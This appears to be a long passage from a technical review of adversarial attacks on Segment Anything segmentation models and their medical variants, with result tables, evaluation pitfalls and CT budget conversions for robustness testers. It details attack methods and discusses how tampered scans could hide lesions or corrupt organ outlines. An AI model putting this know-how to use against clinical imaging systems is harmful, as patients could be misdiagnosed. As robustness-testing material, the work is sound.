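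The most effective loss depended on the perturbation budget. On the driving scenes at 8/255, PGD reduced IoU to 0.191 with SAM's own training loss and to 0.106 with a squared-error loss like that of Zhang and colleagues. At 1/255, the training loss was more effective, reducing IoU to 0.431 compared with 0.489 for the squared error. A tester should therefore run more than one loss and keep the lowest IoU for each image.

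### Attacking the image encoder alone

Attacking hundreds of clicks at once is a roundabout way of reaching what all clicks share, the image embedding. Croce and Hein (2023), in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, attacked the embedding directly:

maximise over |δ| ≤ ε: ‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖²

The search pushes the embedding of the altered image as far as possible from the embedding of the clean one, and its formula includes no prompt, mask or decoder. When the user then clicks, the prompt encoder works normally and the decoder still receives the correct position. But the grid in which the decoder looks up that position no longer describes the image, so the decoder cannot find the object's edges. The method could fail in principle, because the embedding might move a long way in directions that the decoder ignores, but it did not fail in practice.

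Croce and Hein attacked the largest version of SAM with 100 steps of APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. They tested the attack on 100 photographs of everyday scenes from the ADE20K dataset, clicking once inside each of 589 objects. The table shows their results beside Huang and colleagues' results on SA-1B. All figures are IoU with the reference mask.

| Budget | FGSM on the mask (Huang and colleagues) | PGD on the mask, 10 steps (Huang and colleagues) | APGD on the encoder, 100 steps (Croce and Hein) |
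|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.599 |
| 0.5/255 | 0.753 | 0.709 | not tested |
| 1/255 | 0.706 | 0.660 | 0.167 |
| 2/255 | 0.673 | 0.419 | 0.116 |
| 4/255 | 0.656 | 0.278 | 0.094 |
| 8/255 | 0.651 | 0.235 | 0.073 |

At 1/255, the ten-step attack lowered SAM's clean score by about a quarter, and the 100-step attack lowered it by almost three quarters. Both teams tested the same version of SAM, but they used different photographs, and Croce and Hein scored the candidate mask that SAM rated highest, which is the one ordinary software uses. The number of steps therefore cannot explain the whole gap. SAM does not cope well with changes of one brightness level, though someone who saw only the middle columns would conclude that it copes fairly well.

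Croce and Hein tried up to four clicks inside the object and four outside it on the same altered image, but this generally did not restore the correct mask, especially at 8/255. Boxes often produced masks that were almost empty, or that filled the part of the box around the object instead of the object. The exception was a box around the whole image, which makes SAM outline the background, and the attacks could not completely erase that mask. These observations come from a few illustrated examples, and they did not test a box combined with clicks, which is how a clinician would probably try to correct a bad outline.

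One setting of SAM offered some protection, but only against an attacker who did not know about it. SAM's automatic mode, which outlines everything in an image without input from a user, can also process several crops of the image separately and merge the results. With this setting, SAM recovered some objects, especially small ones, apparently because part of a perturbation has less effect than the whole. The team then changed the attack so that most steps used a random crop, between 30% and 90% of the image's width and height, and the recovered masks deteriorated again.

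The encoder attack also worked in *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion* (2025), a study of software that uses SAM to locate harmful content in pictures. The developers attacked SAM's embedding with PGD, which reduced the rate of successful segmentation by 48.97%. The precision of the language model that labelled the content fell by only 9.03%.

On the kidney slice, a budget of 1/255 is about 1.6 HU, well below the ordinary noise of an abdominal scan, so nobody would see the change. But DICOM files usually store whole numbers, so an attacker who alters the stored file within this budget can only change a pixel by 1 HU or not at all. Rounding could remove much of the effect of a perturbation this small, so a tester should round the perturbed scan before running the model.

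### Hiding one object or forcing a chosen mask

An attack on the whole embedding spoils every outline in the image. An attacker who wants to hide one lesion would rather leave the outlines of the liver and kidneys intact. Shen, Li and Wang (2024) studied this case in *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*. The attacker draws a rectangle around an object and tries to make SAM fail to outline it wherever the user clicks inside the rectangle.

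The method lays a regular grid of clicks over the rectangle and uses PGD to lower the average, over those clicks, of the loss that Zhang and colleagues introduced. The team tested it on 200 photographs, using rectangles a third of the image's width and height and clicking at a random point in each. For comparison, they also ran an attack optimized for a single click at the rectangle's centre. On the smallest version of SAM, with a budget of 2/255, the IoU with the clean mask was 0.21 after the centre attack and 0.03 after the grid attack. At 8/255 the gap nearly closed, with IoUs of 0.04 and 0.015. Attacks are therefore better compared at a small budget, because a large one can hide the weakness of a one-click attack.

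They then used the smallest SAM as a surrogate and applied the perturbations to the largest one. Neither attack transferred well at a budget of 8/255. The centre attack left an IoU of 0.44 and the grid attack 0.41. To improve transfer, they computed each step on several copies of the image, randomly making slight changes to the frequency content of each (the balance between smooth areas and fine texture). This keeps the perturbation from relying on features specific to the surrogate. It left an IoU of 0.09 on the largest SAM at the same budget.

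The improved attack had mixed results against variants of SAM with other encoders. At 8/255, the IoU was 0.08 for the smallest EfficientSAM and 0.57 for MobileSAM, both lighter models. Shen and his co-authors also uploaded a few altered photographs to Meta's public SAM demonstration. Some clicks still produced a bad mask, but others in the same rectangle did not. They suspect that the service processes images before the model receives them or has other countermeasures. Because the images were hand-picked, the results can't be used to estimate a success rate, but they do suggest that tests of a hospital's model should include the software that prepares its images.

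Zheng, Zhang and Hao (2023), in *Black-box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)*, tried to make SAM return a chosen mask without knowing the prompt. They picked a second photograph as the target and wanted any click on the first photograph to produce the mask that the same click would give on the second. A high IoU with the target mask therefore means that the attack worked, whereas in every figure above a high IoU means that it failed.

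Optimising over 100 clicks at once, with a budget of 8/255, gave an IoU of 0.58 at those clicks and 0.47 at unseen ones. The team found that the clicks conflict during optimisation, so adding more lowers the score on each. Dropping the clicks and moving the image's embedding towards the target's gave a white-box IoU of 0.76. When the team computed the perturbation on the smallest SAM, the IoU with the target was 0.31 on the middle-sized version and 0.27 on the largest, even with a loss term added to help it transfer.

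Even 0.27 probably overstates the attack's success, because two unrelated masks can overlap by chance. A badly tuned version of the same attack still scored 0.13 to 0.14 on the larger models, which may be close to that chance level. So in 2023, an attacker with access only to a related model could often destroy SAM's mask but could seldom control what replaced it. This is somewhat reassuring for drug trials and radiotherapy, where a carefully shaped wrong outline is the most dangerous outcome. It is less clear how far these results apply to models that others have fine-tuned from SAM. *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* notes that few encoder attacks had been tested on such models.

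### The study that found SAM resistant to black-box attacks

Jankowski, Sobieski and colleagues (2024) reported a more reassuring result in *Red-Teaming Segment Anything Model*. They used 100 photographs from SAM's training collection, each showing one person. A separate program, given the word "person", drew a box around the person, and SAM outlined the person in the box. The team kept the box fixed and tried to invert the mask.

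White-box attacks succeeded easily. A repeated version of FGSM, with steps of one brightness level, reduced the IoU to 0.014. The team's own attack, designed to alter only the 2,653 most influential pixels at each step, reduced it to 0.017. The second attack is more noticeable than this suggests, because some pixels changed by almost the full range from black to white. When the team added random noise to the altered images, the second attack quickly lost its effect, while the repeated FGSM still worked on average under noise as large as the perturbation itself.

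The two black-box attacks mostly failed. SIMBA, which tries random changes and keeps those that help the attack, visibly changed the pictures but still left an IoU of 0.67. EBAD, a transfer attack that combines several surrogates, left an IoU of 0.96. Jankowski and colleagues attribute EBAD's failure to its surrogates, which were ordinary segmentation networks much smaller than SAM. One had 44.5 million weights, compared with SAM's 636 million.

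This explanation fits the work of Shen and colleagues, who brought the largest SAM down to 0.09 using a smaller SAM as the surrogate. But EBAD's numbers look wrong for another reason. The mean squared difference between its altered photographs and the originals was 29,549, a typical change of about 172 brightness levels out of 255. A photograph altered that heavily should be almost unrecognisable, so it is hard to believe that SAM would still return 96% of the original mask. An error in the pipeline or the measurement seems more likely.

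SIMBA's result is more informative because it suggests that attacking SAM by trial and error, without its weights or a related model, was difficult in 2024. This should give hospitals little reassurance, since attackers can download related models for free.

### Set-ups that make a model look safer than it is

The most common fault is running the attack for too few steps. With FGSM, which takes a single step, Huang and colleagues measured an IoU of 0.673 at 2/255 and 0.651 at 8/255. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so a good search should have kept finding more damage, as PGD did. An IoU curve that flattens far above zero is a reason to suspect the attack. Their test at the smallest budget, 0.5/255, has a different flaw. Its steps of 1/255 are twice as large as the budget, so almost every pixel jumps from one limit to the other and the search can't settle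 in between. The true damage at that budget is probably greater than the table shows.

Researchers had already found this problem in ordinary segmentation models, which sort pixels into a fixed list of classes. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (2023) found that a large number of steps is essential and that several models reported to be robust had no robustness. *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023) concluded that existing attacks severely overestimated robustness. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* (Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity, 2024) retested well-known robust models with a broader set of attacks. Most were far more sensitive than earlier reports had indicated, and different models were vulnerable to different attacks, so a single attack is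 a poor basis for ranking them.

Testing with only one prompt also misleads. Zhang and colleagues' scores of 0.049 at the attacked click and 0.42 at other clicks come from the same kind of perturbation, and a report that gives only one of them covers either an attacker who knows the click or one who guessed wrong. Results also depend on the type of prompt. Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust SAM* that a PGD attack made for a click can leave the mask from a box intact, and they count an attack as successful only if the IoU with the clean mask falls below 0.5 for both prompts. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*, also found boxes harder to attack than clicks or phrases on SAM 3. Testing only with clicks is therefore close to useless for a medical version that takes boxes.

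The definition of a successful attack can be too broad or too narrow. If any change to the mask counts, almost every attack succeeds, including an FGSM attack that leaves two thirds of the overlap. Even without an attack, SAM's mask had an IoU of 0.911 with the reference in the SA-1B test. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the new mask is empty or much smaller, which suits their goal but would miss a mask that extends into the neighbouring organ. Huang and colleagues saw such enlarged masks after PGD.

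Averages can also hide a failure. Huang and colleagues' main score is the mean of the IoU for the object and the IoU for the background. Under PGD at 8/255, the object scored 0.235 and the background scored 0.980, because most of the photograph is background. The mean was 0.607, which makes the damage look moderate. The distortion would be worse for a small tumour on a large slice, so a tester should report the score for the target alone.

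An attack made for an older model can make a newer one look safer than it is. In *Vanish into Thin Air*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran five published attacks on both SAM and SAM 2 at a budget of 10/255. One of them, DarkSAM, cut SAM's score by 98.25% and SAM 2's by only 22.26%. The team attributes the difference to SAM 2's use of the first frame's prompt and its memory of earlier frames. Altering one frame in the middle of a video had little effect because the memory still held clean frames. The same probably applies to a CT scan that SAM 2 processes as a video, so a test that perturbs a single slice could badly understate the risk.

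The same pattern appears in SAM 3 with some attacks. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) adapted older attacks into universal perturbations, which have to work on many images. Without an attack, SAM 3 had an average precision of 59.43, on a scale to 100 that rewards finding every matching object with an accurate mask. The score was 58.46 under the grid attack of Shen and colleagues and 59.52 under DarkSAM, so testing with only these two attacks would have made SAM 3 look robust. Other older attacks lowered the score much more. One that Long and colleagues designed to work for both clicks and boxes reduced it to 47.54. GRAT, an attack from 2024, reduced it to 21.76, close to the 18.73 that Wang, Zhang and Yang reached with an attack designed around SAM 3's own scoring.

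A few quick checks catch most of these errors. The tester can run ten times as many steps to see whether the damage grows, and can start the search from several random points. The most useful check is to raise the budget to a level that visibly ruins the image, such as 64/255. If the mask is still intact, the attack is almost certainly faulty, and its results at smaller budgets are meaningless.

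## Testing a model against one perturbation made for many images and prompts

An attacker who makes a perturbation for one image needs that image in advance and must run the model on it many times. For a CT scan of 300 slices, 100 search steps per slice would delay the scan by 30,000 passes through the model. With a universal perturbation, the attacker computes one pattern from other images and adds it to each new slice, which takes one addition per pixel. Someone who can edit the program that prepares the slices could store the pattern there and attack scans without opening them.

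### The search over many images

The universal version of the attack problem averages the loss over images x and prompts p:

maximise over |δ| ≤ ε: average over x and p of Loss(f(x, p), f(x + δ, p))

Every term contains the same δ, so the gradients from different images can point in opposite directions. If brightening one pixel raises the loss by 3 on one photograph and lowers it by 3 on another, the average gradient at that pixel is 0 and the search doesn't change that pixel. Gradients from different prompts can conflict in the same way.

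The final score has to come from images that were not used to find the perturbation. For scans, these images have to come from other patients, because neighbouring slices from one patient are nearly identical.

In *SAM Meets UAP*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much harder it is to attack many images with one perturbation than to attack a single image. They scored each attack by the IoU between SAM's masks before and after it, using photographs from SA-1B, a random click and a budget of 10/255. An ordinary search on a single photograph reduced the IoU to 0. When they switched to a new photograph at every step, as a universal attack requires, the IoU on 100 unseen photographs was 0.595. Random noise within the same budget gave an IoU of 0.870. Tests of universal attacks always need this noise control, because part of any drop comes from the noise alone.

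### Two ways to build a pattern for SAM

Han and colleagues blamed the weak result on a target that changed with every photograph, so they stopped attacking photographs and worked on the pattern itself. Their method borrows from contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar embeddings to two versions of one image and different embeddings to unrelated images. Here the network stays fixed and only the pattern changes. The search uses three kinds of embedding from SAM's image encoder:

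- q, for the pattern alone, treated as if it were an image
- k₊, for the pattern added to a random photograph
- k₋, for each of 100 ordinary photographs, which the program computes once and stores

The search then minimises

loss = −log [ exp(q·k₊/τ) / (exp(q·k₊/τ) + Σ exp(q·k₋/τ)) ]

where τ, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the most similar photographs count. The loss is low when the pattern gives nearly the same embedding with or without a photograph underneath, and when that embedding is unlike those of ordinary photographs. In effect, the pattern drowns out whatever is in the picture.

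This reduced the IoU on the 100 unseen photographs from 0.595 to 0.150. Most of the attack's gain came from adding photographs to the pattern. Adding random noise instead gave an IoU of 0.811. The stored photographs helped too, since a bank of one gave 0.389. Han and colleagues also compared the embeddings from SAM's encoder by their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. An attacked photograph and its clean original scored 0.40, lower than the 0.55 for two unrelated photographs.

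The search uses no prompts, so the pattern should work with any prompt. It did in the illustrated examples, but masks shrank after a click, whereas after a box they grew and had blurred edges. A tester of a box-prompted medical version should therefore look for outlines that spread beyond the organ as well as for missing ones. Croce and Hein also explored universal versions of their encoder attack.

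Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024), in *DarkSAM*, kept the prompts in the search. For each photograph, the program picks 10 random prompts and merges SAM's masks into one map of the objects present. The attack then has two parts:

total loss = spatial loss + 0.1 × frequency loss

The spatial part pushes the scores of object pixels below 0 and those of background pixels above 0. The frequency part splits the image into smooth shapes and fine texture, and favours patterns that change the texture but not the shapes. It targets texture because earlier work had found that SAM depends on it more than on shape.

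Each pattern was computed from only 100 photographs and tested on 2,000 others from each of four datasets: ADE20K and COCO (everyday scenes), Cityscapes (streets) and SA-1B. The perturbation budget was 10/255, and the attacked model was the smallest SAM. The table gives the IoU with the reference mask, averaged over patterns from all four sources.

| Test images | Click, clean | Click, attacked | Box, clean | Box, attacked |
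|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE20K | 0.654 | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.102 |
| COCO | 0.628 | 0.069 | 0.790 | 0.169 |
| Cityscapes | 0.507 | 0.002 | 0.646 | 0.033 |
| SA-1B | 0.772 | 0.076 | 0.894 | 0.113 |

The source images have a large effect that the averages don't show. A pattern computed on SA-1B reduced the click IoU on COCO to 0.009, while one computed on Cityscapes reduced it only to 0.222. Zhou and colleagues attribute this difference to the narrow range of scenes in Cityscapes. CT slices vary even less, so a pattern computed only on abdominal CT might transfer poorly to other scans, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

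The type of prompt used to compute the pattern also matters. Patterns computed with boxes lowered the click IoU by 0.46 to 0.66, depending on the test dataset, while patterns computed with clicks lowered the box IoU by only 0.22 to 0.54. A tester who computes a pattern with clicks and finds that a box-prompted model withstands it may have tested the wrong pattern. Mixing five clicks and five boxes in the search worked about as well for both.

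The larger model was also harder to attack. With patterns from the same two sources, DarkSAM lowered the click IoU by 0.24 to 0.49 on the middle-sized SAM and by 0.51 to 0.77 on the smallest.

### Why SAM 2 resisted, and what got round it

DarkSAM was far less effective against SAM 2. To find out why, Zhou and colleagues, the group behind DarkSAM, ran two experiments in 2025. In the first, they computed a DarkSAM perturbation on the first frame of a video and added it to all the later frames. SAM 2 still tracked the object well, even at a perturbation budget of 32/255. They suspect that the stored prompt kept directing the model to the right place and that SAM 2's training made it more robust in general.

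In the second experiment, perturbing a single middle frame did little, but perturbing the earlier frames as well did visible damage. With the same perturbation on every frame, each frame's features also drifted further from those of its neighbours and of the first frame as the video went on.

Their attack, UAP-SAM2, uses these findings. It divides each frame into 256 regions and places a random prompt in each, so that the search for a perturbation does not depend on one prompt. The loss has three parts. The first pushes the object's scores towards background. The second moves the frame's embedding away from its clean version and towards those of frames from unrelated videos. The third makes the embeddings of consecutive frames differ, so that the memory is less useful for segmenting the next frame.

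The group tested three video datasets (YouTube-VOS, DAVIS and MOSE), using 100 videos of 15 frames each, and made three image datasets from single frames of the same collections. The clean IoU averaged above 0.76. At 10/255, UAP-SAM2 left the smallest SAM 2 with these scores:

| Dataset | Video, UAP-SAM2 | Video, DarkSAM recomputed for SAM 2 | Single frames, UAP-SAM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube-VOS | 0.370 | 0.675 | 0.275 |
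| DAVIS | 0.425 | 0.570 | 0.485 |
| MOSE | 0.337 | 0.520 | 0.501 |

This improves on DarkSAM, but SAM 2 still kept a third to a half of the overlap. The lead was smaller over the best older method, UAPGD, a universal version of PGD that left an overlap of 0.426 on YouTube-VOS.

The paper's "box" results are easy to misread because the label describes how the group computed each pattern, while the scores come from clicks. One comparison attack shows this, since it uses no prompts in its search and its scores under "click" and "box" are identical. A separate check with five random boxes also found strong attacks, but the main tables don't measure how well the attacks work on a model that takes boxes. The videos were also short; a CT scan can easily have twenty times as many slices as they had frames.

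Memory protects SAM 2 only while the stored contents are good. In *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026) exploited bad memory contents. Their attack needs a new perturbation for each video, so it is not universal, but it gives the best evidence on how long one bad memory lasts.

They noticed that when SAM 2.1 becomes less confident, its candidate masks start to disagree and its attention spreads to other parts of the frame. Those regions, called distractors, are places where the tracker could plausibly go wrong. The attack finds them by running a clean copy and an attacked copy of the video side by side. It collects regions that resemble the target, that the decoder proposed but did not choose, or that draw attention in the attacked copy. A small bank stores the features of up to 10 recurring distractors. The search then lowers the scores on the target,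 raises them on the strongest distractors and makes the target's features resemble those in the bank.

The team tested this on the largest version of SAM 2.1, using 104 videos of 100 frames each. They measured tracking quality as the average IoU between the box around the predicted mask and the true box.

| Condition | Budget | Tracking quality | Frames with mask entirely off target | Frames with empty mask |
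|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 0.836 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| UAP-SAM2, every frame | 8/255 | 0.689 | 2.5% | 2.2% |
| Distractor attack, every frame | 8/255 | 0.420 | 10.8% | 15.8% |
| Distractor attack, first frame only | 4/255 | 0.076 | 9.3% | 65.7% |

Altering only the first frame, with half the budget, did much more damage than altering all of them, apparently because the search can focus entirely on the frame that SAM 2 keeps in memory for the rest of the video. To compute the best version, the attacker also needs the next 20 frames but doesn't change them. A version that used only the first frame still reduced the quality to 0.131.

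This appears to contradict the 2025 experiments, in which a first-frame pattern failed. The results probably differ because the attacks were optimized for different goals. DarkSAM was designed to spoil a mask, and it was also weak as a first-frame attack in the newer study, leaving tracking quality at 0.803. Attacks designed to corrupt what enters memory reduced tracking quality far more.

### SAM 3: phrases, presence and memory

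Wang and colleagues aimed their universal attack at SAM 3's final score, the product of a candidate's match score and the presence probability. They computed the perturbation from 100 photographs, with up to four correct phrases for each, at a budget of 8/255. The loss lowers the final scores, shrinks the surviving masks, moves them away from the clean ones and pushes the image features away from their clean values.

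Average precision (AP) fell to 18.73 only when the attack targeted the product of the presence probability and the match scores. Attacking the match scores alone left an AP of 37.45, and attacking the presence probability alone had almost no effect, leaving an AP of 57.34. One fixed pattern apparently cannot force the presence probability down on many photographs by itself.

The features matter at least as much to the attack as the scores. Removing the feature term weakened the attack more than removing any other term, and GRAT, which starts from a universal perturbation, came close to the full method even though it does not target presence. SAM 3's new decision step therefore adds a weakness to the one already in the image encoder, which was enough to produce most of the attack's effect.

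The pattern also cut SAM 3.1's AP from 45.75 to 13.66 without being recomputed. In 15-frame videos, perturbing only the first frame lowered AP by 4.00 points on the clean frames after it. Perturbing the first 14 frames lowered AP by 10.36 points on the last frame, which was clean. A pattern made for still images therefore lowers accuracy on later frames through the model's memory, but much less than a pattern designed to do so.

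A month later, in September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published AdvPCS, which searches for one pattern that works across frames, prompt types and phrases. It computes the pattern against the prompts that are hardest to attack. At each step, it compares paraphrases of the phrase written by a language model, clicks at the left, centre and right of the object, and boxes at the original size or enlarged by 15% and 30%. It keeps the prompt of each type for which SAM 3 gives the highest probability that the object exists. The search then pushes both the presence score and the candidates' scores towards a probability of 1%, with five times the weight on boxes. For videos, it also steers the changes in memory away from those in the clean video.

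The group computed all its patterns on SA-Co, the dataset released with SAM 3, at a perturbation size of 10/255. With phrase prompts, the IoU on SA-Co videos fell from 0.685 to 0. On the three other video datasets, the average IoU fell from 0.747 to 0.075 with one click, but only from 0.839 to 0.353 with a box. Five clicks helped slightly compared with one, and the average fell from 0.834 to 0.197. On single images, the average fell from 0.876 to 0.054 even with a box.

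Boxes protected SAM 3's video tracking only briefly. In November 2026, Shen, Liu and Ding introduced AUV, which attacks the memory directly, in *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation*. They found that earlier attacks could empty the first mask and still leave the object in memory. The mask contains only the pixels that score above 0, but the memory encoder receives the scores themselves. If the object's pixels score −1 and the background scores −10, the mask is empty, but the scores still show the object's shape.

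AUV first pushes the memory of the first frame towards what SAM 3 would store for an empty mask. It then evens out the features that SAM 3 computes from memory in each later frame, so that no location stands out. On DAVIS, with a budget of 10/255, the standard video score (the average of IoU and outline accuracy) fell from 0.891 to 0.076 with box prompts and from 0.922 to 0.084 with full-mask prompts. UAP-SAM2, recomputed for SAM 3, lowered the scores to 0.474 and 0.554.

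AUV also caused failures sooner. With mask prompts, its first failed frame came 5.5% of the way through a video on average, compared with 52.5% for UAP-SAM2. When the pattern appeared only from frame 20 onward, SAM 3 still failed on 88% of those frames, so the clean frames already in memory gave it little protection. The attack was weaker on MOSEv2, a collection of crowded and difficult videos, where it lowered the score from 0.603 to 0.246.

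### Comparing SAM, SAM 2 and SAM 3

| Model | Attack | Budget | Test images | Prompt | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, smallest | DarkSAM | 10/255 | Photographs, 4 datasets | Click | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| SAM, smallest | DarkSAM | 10/255 | Photographs, 4 datasets | Box | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| SAM 2, smallest | UAP-SAM2 | 10/255 | Videos, 3 datasets | Click | above 0.76 | 0.38 |
| SAM 3 | AdvPCS | 10/255 | Videos, same 3 datasets | Click | 0.75 | 0.07 |
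| SAM 3 | AdvPCS | 10/255 | Videos, same 3 datasets | Box | 0.84 | 0.35 |
| SAM 3 | AUV | 10/255 | DAVIS videos | Box | 0.89 (IoU and outline) | 0.08 (IoU and outline) |
| SAM 3 | Wang and colleagues | 8/255 | Photographs, 5 datasets | Phrase | 59.43 (AP) | 18.73 (AP) |

The table does not show that SAM 2 is the most robust of the three models. Its row uses the oldest attack designed for video, and the distractor study reduced SAM 2.1's tracking to almost nothing with a different method. The closest comparison is between the click rows for SAM 2 and SAM 3, which share a budget and three video collections but use different attacks and different samples of videos. AP cannot be compared with IoU because AP also penalises missed and extra objects.

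The same attack can have little effect on a model in one study and a large effect on the same model in another. Wang and colleagues adapted UAP-SAM2 to SAM 3 and found that it lowered AP only from a clean 59.43 to 56.82. In the AdvPCS study, UAP-SAM2 cut SAM 3's average IoU on images from 0.817 to 0.116. The grid attack of Shen, Li and Wang left an AP of 58.46 in the first study but an IoU of 0.230 in the second.

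Part of the difference probably comes from how much training went into each pattern. Wang and colleagues used 100 photographs and about 200 updates, while the AdvPCS group used 1,500 frames and went through them 15 times. The budgets also differed, at 8/255 and 10/255, and small changes in this range matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues' own attack left an AP of 56.73 at 4/255, 18.73 at 8/255 and 5.81 at 16/255. A weak score for a competitor's attack is therefore poor evidence that a model resists it. A tester should rerun the attack with more images and updates before trusting such a score.

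### What this could mean for a CT scan

None of these seven studies used medical images. The test material was photographs and ordinary videos, so everything that follows about CT is inference.

A pattern for photographs can change red, green and blue separately. A stored CT slice has no colour, so an attacker who alters the file can only use a grey pattern, which probably weakens the attack. An attacker who alters the prepared image does not have this limit. A pattern computed at the model's input size must also still work after it is shrunk to fit the stored slice, and none of the studies measured whether it does.

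The memory results are more worrying for models such as MedSAM2, because the middle slice, where the user draws the box, serves as the first video frame. If the results carried over, damaging this one slice could spoil the outline of the whole organ. The first-frame attack used a budget of 4/255, which is about 6 HU in the abdominal window. An attacker could easily guess that the user will choose a slice near the middle of the organ, or could avoid guessing by adding a universal pattern to every slice.

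Suppose a kidney spans 40 slices and the model fails at the same rates as under the first-frame attack. About 26 slices would have an empty mask, 4 would have a mask somewhere else, and 10 would have a mask that still overlaps the kidney. An empty mask is obviously wrong for an object in plain view in a video, but every organ ends somewhere in a stack of slices, so a run of empty masks can look like the top or bottom of the kidney. A program that calculates volume from these masks would underestimate the kidney's size.

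Outlines that move to a neighbouring structure may be even harder to catch. Abdominal scans contain many look-alikes, such as loops of bowel, vessels and second lesions. Video tests give mixed evidence on whether look-alikes make drifting worse. With the distractor attack on every frame, masks missed the target entirely in 18.4% of frames in underwater videos chosen for their many distractors, compared with 4.5% in GOT-10k, a general collection. But the rate in LaSOT-ext, another general collection, was 11.7%, slightly higher than in the second distractor-heavy set.

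A tester can check most of this on a few dozen scans by running the model with the pattern on all slices, on the prompted slice only, and on all slices except the prompted one. If the results with only the prompted slice attacked are nearly as bad as with all slices attacked, the stored memory is the weak point. The results should include the Dice score for each slice and the total volume, because an average over the whole scan can hide an outline that stops halfway up the organ. Repeating the three runs with random noise at the same budget shows how much of the loss is due to the pattern. Drawing a second box on a failed slice is also useful, because the video studies did not test whether a new box on an attacked frame brings the object back.

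## Testing medical versions of the model on CT and MRI scans

Researchers have published few attacks on medical versions of SAM. The two main results seem to contradict each other, mostly because the studies computed their perturbations on very different surrogates. In one study, a perturbation computed on public SAM cut the mean Dice of an abdominal CT model from 81.88 to 5.22. In the other, a model trained on a large collection of 3D scans withstood attacks better than ordinary networks. Both studies give their perturbation budgets in brightness levels, so a tester first has to work out how large those changes are on a scan.

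### The budget in Hounsfield units

In the 400 HU abdominal window (−125 to 275 HU), the usual budgets of 8 and 10 levels are about 13 and 16 HU. Other windows give very different figures:

| Window | Width | 8/255 | 10/255 | A stored change of 12.5 HU, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 150 HU | 4.7 HU | 5.9 HU | 21 |
| Abdomen | 400 HU | 12.5 HU | 15.7 HU | 8 |
| Lung | 1,500 HU | 47 HU | 59 HU | 2.1 |
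| Very wide | 2,000 HU | 63 HU | 78 HU | 1.6 |

On a standard abdominal CT scan, pixel brightness in healthy liver typically varies with a standard deviation of roughly 10 to 15 HU, and thin slices are noisier. A perturbation that moves every pixel up or down by 12.5 HU adds about as much variation again. If the original noise is 12 HU, the total is √(12² + 12.5²), or about 17 HU. Noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the radiation dose, so the attacked slice looks about as grainy as one taken at half the dose. A radiologist might notice the grain but would have little reason to suspect tampering. On CT, a perturbation of 2 or 3 levels is fairly described as too small to notice, but one of 8 or 10 levels is better described as easy to mistake for scan noise.

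Faint lesions set a stricter limit. A liver lesion 20 HU darker than the tissue around it differs from that tissue by 13 levels. An attack with a budget of 8 levels can brighten the lesion by 8 and darken the surrounding liver by 8, which is more than enough to erase the difference. An empty mask would then be correct, and a radiologist would miss the lesion too. A test on faint lesions should therefore keep twice the budget below the lesion's contrast. For a 20 HU lesion, a budget of 4 levels (4/255) leaves about 7 HU of contrast in the worst case.

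If an attacker alters the stored file, clipping removes most changes to the air around the patient, bowel gas and dense bone before the slice reaches the model. The attacker can therefore change the model's input less than the perturbation budget implies.

The choice of window matters more, because the hospital's software sets the window after the attacker has finished. A change computed for the abdominal window reaches the model at about a quarter of its strength if the software uses a lung window, and at more than twice its strength if it uses a liver window (last column of the table). A tester can account for this by including windowing and resizing in the search for the change, so that the gradient is zero wherever clipping would undo the change.

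MRI brightness has no fixed unit, so a perturbation budget on an MRI scan is only a fraction of whatever intensity range the software rescales. The best substitute for the Hounsfield units (HU) used in CT is a multiple of the noise. The tester measures the noise as the standard deviation in a patch of uniform tissue after rescaling and reports it with the budget.

### Attacking a private model through public SAM

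*Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who has SAM's public weights and the image to be attacked, but nothing from the private model fine-tuned from SAM, including its weights, its training data and a description of its task. The medical target was SAMed, which adds LoRA bypasses to SAM's encoder and outlines abdominal organs without a prompt.

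The obvious attack, which pushes a slice's SAM embedding as far as possible from its clean value, transfers only partly to SAMed. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the gradient, which is a product of terms, one for each block of the encoder. Fine-tuning changes every term. If each of 12 blocks responded 5% more strongly, the product would grow by about 80%. Real changes point in many directions and partly cancel, but the attack still tends to find perturbations that damage SAM more than SAMed.

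Their attack, UMI-GRAT, has three steps:

1. Compute a universal starting perturbation once, on SAM's largest encoder, from 10,000 ImageNet photographs and 10,000 from SA-1B. Each update averages two versions of the perturbation. The search adjusts one to fool SAM on the current photograph with as little change as possible, and the other with five ordinary attack steps. The result should do damage by itself and also be a good place to start.
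2. Adapt the start to the slice with one FGSM step of 4 levels, which moves the slice's average features towards those of photographs, where SAM's gradients are more reliable.
3. Run ten steps of 2 levels each, within a budget of 10 levels, on a loss that tolerates changed weights.

That loss, the gradient robust loss, is

loss = ‖ d_m + (1/(m − 1)) · Σ rᵢ dᵢ ‖

where dᵢ is the difference between the attacked and clean features after block i, m is the last block, and each rᵢ is a random number. An ordinary embedding attack uses only d_m. The random terms imitate the unknown changes that fine-tuning made, so the search favours perturbations that still work when the blocks behave somewhat differently.

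The table gives SAMed's scores on abdominal CT under attacks computed using only the public SAM. MI-FGSM repeats FGSM, carrying momentum from step to step. The four methods below it are stronger and designed to transfer to other models. BSR, for example, shuffles and rotates blocks of the image while searching for the perturbation.

| Attack | Mean Dice | Mean Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.88 | 20.64 |
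| MI-FGSM | 40.83 | 64.42 |
| PGN | 43.15 | 58.03 |
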